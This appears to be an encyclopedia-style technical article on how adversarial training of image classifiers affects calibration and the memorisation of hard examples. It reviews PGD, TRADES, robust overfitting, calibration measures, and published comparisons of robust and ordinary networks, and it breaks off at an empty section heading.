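# How adversarial training affects calibration and the memorisation of hard training examples

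## Adversarial training, calibration and hard examples defined

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. An algorithm slightly alters each training image in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered copy. The resulting networks resist attack far better than normally trained ones, but they misclassify more unaltered images. Adversarial training also changes how confident a network is in its answers and how it fits the odd, ambiguous or wrongly labelled images that any large training set contains.

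Nearly all the experiments use a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and SVHN consists of house numbers from street photographs.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. The label y is the correct class, and a loss function ℓ turns the probabilities and the label into a number that training reduces. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability f gives the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

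An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed very slightly and that the network now misclassifies. The change can be too small for a person to see, and it can succeed on images that the network had classified correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated defence against such changes as an optimisation problem with two nested parts:

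min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], where no entry of δᵢ exceeds ε in size

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and δᵢ for the change to training image i. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the allowed change that makes the loss on that image as large as possible. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change. An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single colour value. It is often 8/255, which means that each colour value of each pixel may move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead.

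Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers usually approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
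4. Where a value has gone beyond the budget, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically ten times, and train on the result.

"Descent" refers to the negative of the loss; the loss itself rises. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel with an original value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which step 4 reduces to 108. Ten steps add ten gradient computations to every training update, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

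An approximate attack could miss the worst change to an image, so a network trained on weak attacks might only appear robust. To check whether PGD has this problem, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated worse points could exist. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones, because the boundary between classes must stay outside a whole box around each image.

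### TRADES and robust distillation

Two variants of the objective recur throughout the literature, and both alter what the network has to output on an attacked image. TRADES comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which splits a network's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so near the decision boundary that an allowed change carries them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each, which Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, write in this form:

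min over θ of Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max over x′ᵢ of KL( f(xᵢ) ‖ f(x′ᵢ) ) ]

The attacked image x′ᵢ lies within the budget around xᵢ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are equal. The weight β balances accuracy against robustness, and Dong and colleagues set it to 6.

In plain adversarial training, the target for an attacked image is its label, which puts all the probability on one class. In the second term of TRADES, the target is the network's own output on the unaltered image. Suppose the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.6 for a blurred photograph of a cat. The second term is zero if the attacked copy gets the same probabilities, whereas plain adversarial training pushes the attacked copy's probability for "cat" towards 1. The first term of TRADES still pushes the unaltered image's probability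 towards 1, so the two methods differ only in degree.

Robust distillation goes further and takes its targets from a second network. An adversarially trained teacher T, whose parameters stay fixed, supplies probabilities for each image, and a student f, often smaller, learns to reproduce them under attack:

min over θ of Σᵢ KL( T(xᵢ) ‖ f(x′ᵢ) )

PGD finds x′ᵢ by attacking the student, while the teacher receives the unaltered image. The teacher outputs a soft label, which might assign a probability of 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and the rest to other classes. Practical versions often add a cross-entropy term for the true label, or flatten both networks' probabilities with a temperature setting.

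### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks can fit their training set perfectly without losing accuracy on new images, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long does considerable harm in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept going down. They called this effect robust overfitting.

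It appeared on every dataset they tried. The table converts their error rates into robust accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | Budget | Best epoch | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
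| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, TRADES also declined, from 55.9% at its best epoch to 49.4% at the end of training. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best epoch, did about as well as the published TRADES result of 56.6%, which had come from an early checkpoint. Much of the apparent progress in training methods was therefore due to when training stopped. Later methods that merely delay the decline also look much better when researchers compare final networks than when they compare best ones. The best-epoch figures are slightly inflated, since Rice and colleagues picked the epoch by its accuracy on the test set.

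They tried remedies including smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on large weights, and data augmentation that masks or blends images. None of these alone beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images could do so at selected epochs, but accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next. The cause of the decline remained open. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defends one explanation, that the decline comes from fitting hard examples. Several groups have tried soft labels as a remedy for this reason.

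### Calibration and three ways to measure it

A network's confidence in a prediction is the highest probability in its output. The network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. It is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident where it is lower.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

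ECE = Σ over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy in the group − mean confidence in the group|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8. Forty have confidence 0.6, and 28 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.7. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10.

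That number doesn't show that the network is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Averaged over all 100 predictions, its confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy 0.76. The gap between those averages is only 0.02, which on its own would make the network look almost perfectly calibrated. A third measure is the mean confidence on wrong answers. The network makes 12 mistakes at confidence 0.9 and 12 at 0.6, so the mean is 0.75.

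Two more imaginary networks, each with an accuracy of 0.76, show that these measures can vary independently. The cautious network gets the same answers right as the first network but has a confidence of 0.7 where the first had 0.9. The uniform network has a confidence of 0.76 in every answer.

| Network | ECE | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
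| Cautious | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The worked example and the cautious network have the same ECE, though the cautious network is underconfident throughout. The uniform network has a perfect ECE, but it also has the highest confidence on its mistakes, and its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE measures the size of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy within each group of predictions, and the difference between mean confidence and accuracy gives the overall direction. A user who wants to catch mistakes by setting aside doubtful predictions needs to compare confidence on wrong answers with confidence on right ones. A training method can therefore improve calibration by one measure but not by another.

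ECE depends on how many groups the researcher chooses, so values from different papers may not be comparable. A robust network also has at least two calibration errors, one on unaltered images and one on attacked images, where accuracy is much lower.

### Memorisation and the long tail

In everyday speech, a network that memorises has learned examples by heart instead of learning a rule. The research literature uses a narrower definition, which compares networks trained with and without a given example. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, state it as follows for example i, with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a training set D:

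mem(i) = P[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when f trains on D ] − P[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when f trains on D without example i ]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. If networks classify a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and in 20% of runs that leave it out, its memorisation value is 0.75. An ordinary photograph might have a value of 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, since networks can learn to classify it from the other images. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too much computation for a large dataset, so researchers estimate the values from many networks trained on random subsets.

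Xu and colleagues call a training image atypical if its memorisation value exceeds 0.15, and about 40% of the training images in CIFAR-100 do. To find atypical test images, they use the influence value, which is the same difference calculated for the network's answer on a test image rather than on the left-out training image. A high influence value means the network gets the test image right largely because it saw that one training image.

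Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that memorisation, which statistics textbooks long treated as a fault, can be necessary for good accuracy on new data. He starts from the premise that real datasets have a long tail. A class such as "bird" contains a few common kinds of picture and many rare ones, and a training set may include only one picture of some rare species. One picture is not enough for the learning algorithm to distinguish a rare group that will turn up again from a labelling mistake. Fitting the label will probably make the network right about the next such bird if the group is real, and it does little damage if the label is wrong, because few test images resemble that picture.

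The gain from memorising can be large because there are so many rare groups. Suppose 10,000 rare groups of images each make up one in 50,000 of the population. Together they account for a fifth of all test images. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 63% of these groups will appear at least once. An algorithm that did not memorise would fail to use relevant training examples for about one test image in eight.

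According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on image classification and language tasks support the argument. The survey also cautions that memorisation can lower accuracy where many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings match typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features. All of this work concerns clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. Memorising a picture of a rare bird may help a network recognise another bird of that species, but still give no protection if an attacker has altered the new picture.

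### Difficulty scores, and three kinds of awkward example

Memorisation value is one way to identify unusual training examples. Studies of adversarial training also use scores that measure difficulty more directly, and Lee and colleagues describe three.

- **Accumulated 0-1 loss** counts how often the network misclassifies the example over the course of training. An example that the network learns in the first epoch and never gets wrong again scores close to zero.
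- **EL2N** is the average length of the error vector, the difference between the network's probabilities and the label. With three classes, the first of them correct, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an error vector of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), whose length is about 0.37. A confident mistake, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, gives about 1.31. The score approximates the size of the gradient that the example contributes to training.
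- **C-score**, short for consistency score, is the expected accuracy on the example among networks trained on random subsets that leave it out. A low C-score marks a hard example.

The C-score is closely related to the memorisation value, whose second term is also accuracy on a left-out example. If networks fit every example they train on, the first term of the memorisation value is 1, so a low C-score implies a high memorisation value. This doesn't hold for an example that networks get wrong even after training on it. Its memorisation value is near zero because including it in training makes almost no difference, even though it is among the hardest examples. This case matters more in adversarial training because attacked images are harder to fit than the originals.

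"Hard", "atypical" and "mislabelled" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. A photograph of a rare breed of dog is atypical, and networks learn it late, but its label is correct and useful. A dog labelled "cat" is just as hard to fit, and fitting it teaches the network something false. A blurred picture that could show either animal may be hard because it lies near the boundary between the two classes, and a label that puts all the probability on one class is then more certain than the picture justifies. These cases look much the same during training, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that mislabelled examples and useful members of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable at that stage. A score computed from training behaviour therefore cannot fully separate the examples worth keeping from the harmful ones.

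The cut-off for counting an example as hard also varies, so two papers on "hard examples" may be describing rather different sets of images. Lee and colleagues often take the 10,000 hardest images of CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training set, while Xu and colleagues use a threshold that covers two fifths of CIFAR-100.

### The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same design. The main public record of clean and robust accuracy is RobustBench, a leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes its test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence: two improved versions of PGD, one attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Each later attack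 runs only on images that the network still classifies correctly. The remaining accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might break more images. If an attack designed for a particular defence lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard ranks the model by the lower figure. Some papers instead use A³, the adaptive auto attack, a faster test of the same kind.

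On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255, a very large network from 2024 still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. It trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A system that combines an ordinary network with a robust one has the highest clean accuracy in the top ten, at 95.23%, with 68.06% robust accuracy. By comparison, the ordinary network on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

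ImageNet is harder, and the perturbation budget there is only 4/255. The best model in RobustBench's tables has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports robust accuracy of about 71%, 11.4 points above the previous record, using a much larger network and a dataset of about a billion images. That result is not in RobustBench's tables.

It is easy to misjudge the loss in clean accuracy from such figures. The leading robust ImageNet model beats the ordinary ResNet-50 in the same table (76.52%), but only because it uses a larger and newer architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary counterparts. Where a published figure existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, at the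 ℓ∞ budgets above. These differences are estimates, because the ordinary figures come from many papers with different training recipes. *VanillaBench* also ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts a different CIFAR-10 model first, at 75.28%. RobustBench places that model second, after a tailored attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple artificial dataset to prove that robustness can reduce accuracy. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, for example 0.9. Many other features follow a normal distribution with mean yη, where η is small, so each one only weakly predicts the label. An ordinary classifier combines these weak features and becomes almost perfectly accurate. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η can shift their means from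 yη to −yη, so that together they favour the wrong class. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the one strong feature, which limits its accuracy to about 90% when p is 0.9.

Later work turned this into a general definition, which Lee and colleagues restate. A feature g is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·g(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robust if the average stays at or above ρ after the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Useful features that fail this second test are called non-robust, because they help the network classify clean images but cause errors on attacked ones. On this view, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the network from using features that carry information about the label.

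Not everyone accepts that we can learn much about photographs from the artificial dataset. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the dataset's attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples, since a shift of 2η moves a feature from one class's typical value to the other's. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to the standard benchmarks, because their images of different classes lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. That argument shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that any known training method can find it from 50,000 images, many of them the only one of their kind.

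## How confident published robust models are, and how well calibrated

Several research groups have measured the confidence of robust networks published by others. The groups agree that adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones. They disagree about calibration, partly because they use different measures and compare against different ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the better-supported result is that most robust networks are underconfident on clean images and have a higher ECE than an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the result depends heavily on the architecture and training recipe.

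### Confidence on right and wrong answers

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures. Forty-nine pairs were for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. The researchers trained the ordinary CIFAR networks themselves, for up to 125 epochs and without extra data. For ImageNet they used ordinary networks published by others, because their own training gave poor results.

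The team recorded each network's confidence on clean images and under two attacks, PGD and the Square Attack. Most of the robust networks had trained on PGD or a similar attack, but none had trained on the Square Attack. The Square Attack needs only the network's outputs, and makes random changes within the perturbation budget until the predicted label changes.

In this paper, "overconfidence" means the mean confidence on wrong answers, regardless of accuracy, so even a badly underconfident network can score well on it. Underconfidence is the mean of 1 − confidence on right answers.

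On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident in nearly all their answers, including the wrong ones. The robust networks were less confident in both right and wrong answers. Under PGD, the ordinary networks became more confident when wrong than when right, but the robust ones did not. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. Under the Square Attack, the robust networks' mean confidence hardly changed, while the ordinary networks' mean confidence varied widely.

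Adversarial training lowers confidence, but two CIFAR-10 architectures had unusually low confidence with or without it. One uses hypersphere embedding, which rescales the network's internal features and final weights to a fixed length, and the other combines three networks. Both were underconfident when right and about as confident when wrong, so their confidence was of little use for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

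Two other design changes seemed more helpful: a different way of shrinking the image inside the network, which members of the same team had developed, and an activation function with learnable parameters. Robust networks with either change stayed highly confident when they were right and were less confident when they were wrong. The evidence for the activation function comes from a single published network.

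### Underconfidence and temperature scaling

Lower confidence improves calibration only if confidence was too high before. Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench. On clean images, the robust models had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary model. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident. The model with hypersphere embedding had an ECE of about 70%.

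To find the direction of the error, they used temperature scaling, a simple correction that one applies after training. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number t:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

Suppose the scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0. With t = 1, the highest probability is 0.67. With t = 0.5 it rises to 0.87, and with t = 2 it falls to 0.51. Changing t never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. If ECE is lowest at a t below 1, the network was underconfident overall.

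Croce and colleagues searched a fine grid of temperatures for each model. The best value was below 1 for most robust models, which means they were underconfident. The only overconfident models in the ℓ∞ comparison were the ordinary network and one trained by maximising each image's distance from the decision boundary instead of using a fixed perturbation budget.

Rescaling removed much, but not all, of the difference in ECE between robust and ordinary models. A single temperature makes all of a network's predictions sharper or all of them flatter, so it cannot correct a network that is overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others. Croce and colleagues concluded that calibration should also be part of robust training itself.

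Most models trained against ℓ2 attacks were also underconfident, with two partial exceptions. One had a lower ECE than the ordinary network before rescaling (1.41% against 3.71%), and another had a slightly lower ECE after rescaling (1.00% against 1.11%). Adversarial training therefore does not always worsen calibration on clean images.

The underconfidence probably arises because robust training fits the network's confidence to attacked images, on which it makes many more mistakes. Suppose a network classifies 60% of a group of attacked images correctly and has learned to give them a confidence of 0.6. Without the attack, it may classify 85% of them correctly. Unless its confidence rises as much, it will be underconfident on the clean images.

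### A doubtful figure for ordinary networks

The RobustBench result seems to contradict Grabinski and colleagues, who report a much lower ECE for robust CIFAR-10 networks than for ordinary ones. Their averages are below.

| Images | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.674 | 0.189 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.681 | 0.269 |
| Attacked with Square | 0.664 | 0.213 |

The figure of 0.189 for robust networks on clean images is close to RobustBench's 21%. For ordinary networks, however, one survey reports 0.674 and the other about 0.04.

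A value of 0.674 cannot be the usual ECE of accurate, confident networks. Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Within any group of predictions, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is never larger than the average distance between confidence and score. This gives an upper limit for the whole test set:

ECE ≤ a × u + (1 − a) × o

Here a is the accuracy, u is the mean of 1 − confidence on right answers, and o is the mean confidence on wrong answers. A network with 95% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.97 when right and 0.70 when wrong has an ECE of at most 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 0.06. A network with the same accuracy could reach an ECE of 0.67 only if its mean confidence on right answers were about 0.35 or lower. The ordinary networks in this comparison have accuracies between 76% and 96%, and the paper describes them as highly confident in all their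 predictions.

The ECE figures for ordinary networks also barely change under attack. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all these networks to zero, and PGD reduces it almost to zero. The ECE of a network that is always wrong equals its mean confidence, so these figures should be far higher under attack than on clean images.

The figures look more like mean confidence on wrong answers, which does not depend on how many answers are wrong. But this explanation does not fit the robust networks, because a mean confidence of 0.19 on mistakes would be implausibly close to 0.1, the lowest confidence possible with ten classes.

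The paper's definition of ECE also has an adjustable exponent. With a very high exponent, ECE approaches the largest gap in any group, which can be large even for an accurate network. But under PGD that gap should be close to 1, because almost all predictions with confidence near 1 are then wrong. Neither explanation accounts for the whole table, and the cause of the discrepancy remains unknown.

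The CIFAR-100 figures have a similar problem. Under PGD, ECE is 0.216 for ordinary networks and 0.231 for robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues point out that ECE reduces to the mean confidence on errors when nearly every answer is wrong. The ordinary networks would then have a mean confidence of only about 0.22, although the paper describes them as highly confident in their false predictions under PGD. The researchers also warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%.

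The claim that robust networks are better calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images depends on these ECE values, and it conflicts with RobustBench. Elsewhere in the paper, Grabinski and colleagues write more cautiously that robust models are "not always better calibrated than vanilla models especially on clean data". The finding that robust networks are less confident when wrong does not depend on the ECE values.

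### Using confidence to detect mistakes

A badly calibrated network can still be useful if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. One measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence.

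Grabinski and colleagues give AUC values for a few CIFAR-10 networks. The robust networks in this table use conventional activation functions and downsampling.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

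On clean images, the ordinary network's confidence was better at identifying mistakes in both cases. The modified downsampling raised the clean AUC of a robust PreActResNet-18 to 0.890, almost the ordinary network's value. The learnable activation function gave a robust WideResNet-28-10 an AUC of 0.897, below the ordinary network's 0.933. Averaged over all the CIFAR networks, confidence identified mistakes on clean images about equally well in robust and ordinary models.

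Under PGD, confidence separates correct answers from mistakes far better in a robust network than in an ordinary one. An attack within the budget can change a robust network's answer mainly where its confidence was already low, so low confidence is a good sign of a mistake. PGD can make an ordinary network misclassify almost any image with high confidence.

In a related test, Grabinski and colleagues checked whether a confidence threshold could separate correct predictions on clean images from wrong predictions on attacked ones. The threshold caught many PGD attacks on robust networks but failed completely on ordinary networks. Against the Square Attack, it was partly successful for both kinds of network and worked almost as well on the ordinary ones. None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the threshold could search for errors with high confidence,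 so these results do not establish that confidence would be a secure defence.

#### Unseen attacks

On the CIFAR datasets, ordinary networks were more accurate than robust ones under the Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that robust networks overfit the kind of attack they trained on. Their ImageNet results do not fit this interpretation well, since the Square Attack left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 11.5% accuracy and the five robust networks with between 42% and 61%. The robust CIFAR networks also do far better than ordinary ones under AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack. The ordinary networks' advantage on CIFAR may therefore come from a weak version of the Square Attack, for example one with few attempts per image.

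#### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set corrupted by blur, noise or bad weather rather than by an attacker, the robust networks were again much less confident in their mistakes. On average, their confidence was also a somewhat better guide to which answers were wrong, but it was a worse guide when the corruption altered the colours, as with fog or changes in brightness, contrast or saturation.

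Confidence should also be low when an image belongs to none of the classes a network knows. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images from CIFAR-100, house numbers from SVHN and photographs of textures. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were generally worse than an ordinary network at giving these images lower confidence than CIFAR-10 images. Extra training data helped ordinary networks but gave robust ones no similar benefit. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks did about as well as ordinary ones. A network with low confidence overall can therefore still be poor at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because it can be almost as unsure about the familiar ones.

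### ImageNet and newer architectures

Grabinski and colleagues tested five robust ImageNet networks, all ResNets. These were less confident in their mistakes and had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the ordinary networks, but an ordinary network's confidence was the best at separating right from wrong answers on clean images.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, covered a much wider range of architectures, measuring nine properties of 326 ImageNet networks, including 11 pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Five of the nine properties differed between the two groups at their loosest threshold for significance. With adversarial training, mean clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74% and calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068.

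These calibration errors look tiny because Hesse and colleagues took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of ECE and a second measure, the adaptive calibration error (ACE). ACE uses the probabilities for every class, not only the predicted one. For each class, it sorts the images into ranges by the probability of that class, then averages the gaps between probability and actual frequency. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, and so are the gaps. An ECE of 0.05 and an ACE of 0.0005 would give a combined error of 0.005.

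The evidence for the increase is weak, with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pairs are also not fully independent, because two of the ordinary networks each appear in two pairs, with robust counterparts from different research groups.

The individual results show why the average is hard to interpret. This table lists 10 of the 11 pairs. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design, and Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

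| Architecture | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.0077 | 0.0078 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.0083 | 0.0081 |
| ConvNeXt-B (two robust versions) | 0.0089 | 0.0075 and 0.0069 |
| ConvNeXt-L (two robust versions) | 0.0064 | 0.0073 and 0.0069 |
| Swin-B | 0.0030 | 0.0083 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0034 | 0.0072 |

The error more than doubled for both transformers in the table, though two models are too few to establish a general rule for transformers. For the ConvNeXt networks it changed little, and in three of six cases it fell. The ordinary ConvNeXts started with errors about three to four times that of the ordinary ResNet-50, so the choice of architecture and training recipe can matter more than adversarial training.

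#### The attempt to reproduce the earlier result

Hesse and colleagues also repeated the earlier ImageNet comparison with a similar set of networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2), this time using only ECE. The average ECE was 0.272 for the ordinary versions and 0.088 for the robust versions. They concluded that the earlier finding holds for such networks but not for a broader set.

This does not agree with the paper's other figures. On the combined measure, adversarial training made both ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2 worse. The paper also gives an average ECE of only 0.040 for five ordinary ResNets, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. If both averages came from the same trained networks, the Wide ResNet-50-2 would need an ECE of at least 0.62 to bring the other average up to 0.272. A network with one of the lower combined errors in the survey could hardly have an ECE that high,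 so the two averages almost certainly come from different trained versions.

One possible explanation is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. It lowers confidence, and combined with training on blended images it can make a network strongly underconfident. A robust network would then look well calibrated by comparison. Hesse and colleagues name the architectures in their reproduction but do not specify the training recipes or say whether the labels were smoothed. Their results do show that the recipe can affect calibration without adversarial training. When the same five ResNet architectures were trained with two newer recipes that used a different loss and more data augmentation, average ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.085 and 0.103.

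The ordinary ResNet-50 used by Grabinski and colleagues raises a similar question, because its clean accuracy is 76.13% in one of their tables and 80.37% in another. The first figure comes from a sample of 10,000 images, but sampling alone would rarely produce so large a difference. They may have used two versions of the model, and it is unclear which one the reported ECE belongs to.

#### Correlations and vision-language models

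Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration error (0.07, p = 0.23). This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because most of the networks were not adversarially trained. The robustness measure also used fairly weak attacks. On that measure, one group of ordinary networks trained with a newer recipe kept 47% of their clean accuracy, nearly as much as the 52% for adversarially trained networks. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary group kept 5% and the adversarially trained networks kept 68%.

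The survey also covers vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names. Their combined calibration error was 0.0337, compared with 0.0044 for ordinary networks with corresponding architectures. None of the 11 adversarially trained networks is a vision-language model, so these figures do not show how adversarial training would affect the calibration of such models.

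### Other differences between robust and ordinary networks

Surveys of published models cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training, because each team chose its own data, architecture, augmentation, labels and stopping point, and these choices also affect confidence. To isolate it, researchers would have to train two networks that differ only in whether they were trained adversarially.

In the CIFAR-10 pairs of Grabinski and colleagues, many of the robust networks had used extra photographs or synthetic images, but none of the ordinary ones had. In ten of the 49 pairs, the robust network was more accurate on clean images, the reverse of the usual trade-off. One robust WideResNet-70-16 had a clean accuracy of 92.23%, compared with 87.91% for its ordinary counterpart. That ordinary network was also paired with several other robust ones, so the survey's 71 pairs are not all independent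 comparisons.

Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison even when the data are the same. A robust network that makes twice as many mistakes as an ordinary one should be less confident, so its lower mean confidence may reflect its lower accuracy rather than better calibration. A fairer test would compare networks of equal accuracy, or train one architecture with several perturbation budgets, starting from zero, and measure confidence and accuracy at each.

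*Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, a newer project, describes a benchmark that uses the same architectures, data augmentation, attack limits and evaluation measures throughout. This removes several of the differences that make the published models hard to compare. The project studies selective classification, in which a network may give no answer when its prediction is too uncertain.

Averages over a whole test set also don't show which images a network classifies with low confidence. Two robust networks could have the same ECE and mean confidence even if one has low confidence mainly on ambiguous images and the other is equally confident on all images. Researchers can only tell them apart by looking at groups of images or individual ones.

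### Calibration on easily attacked images

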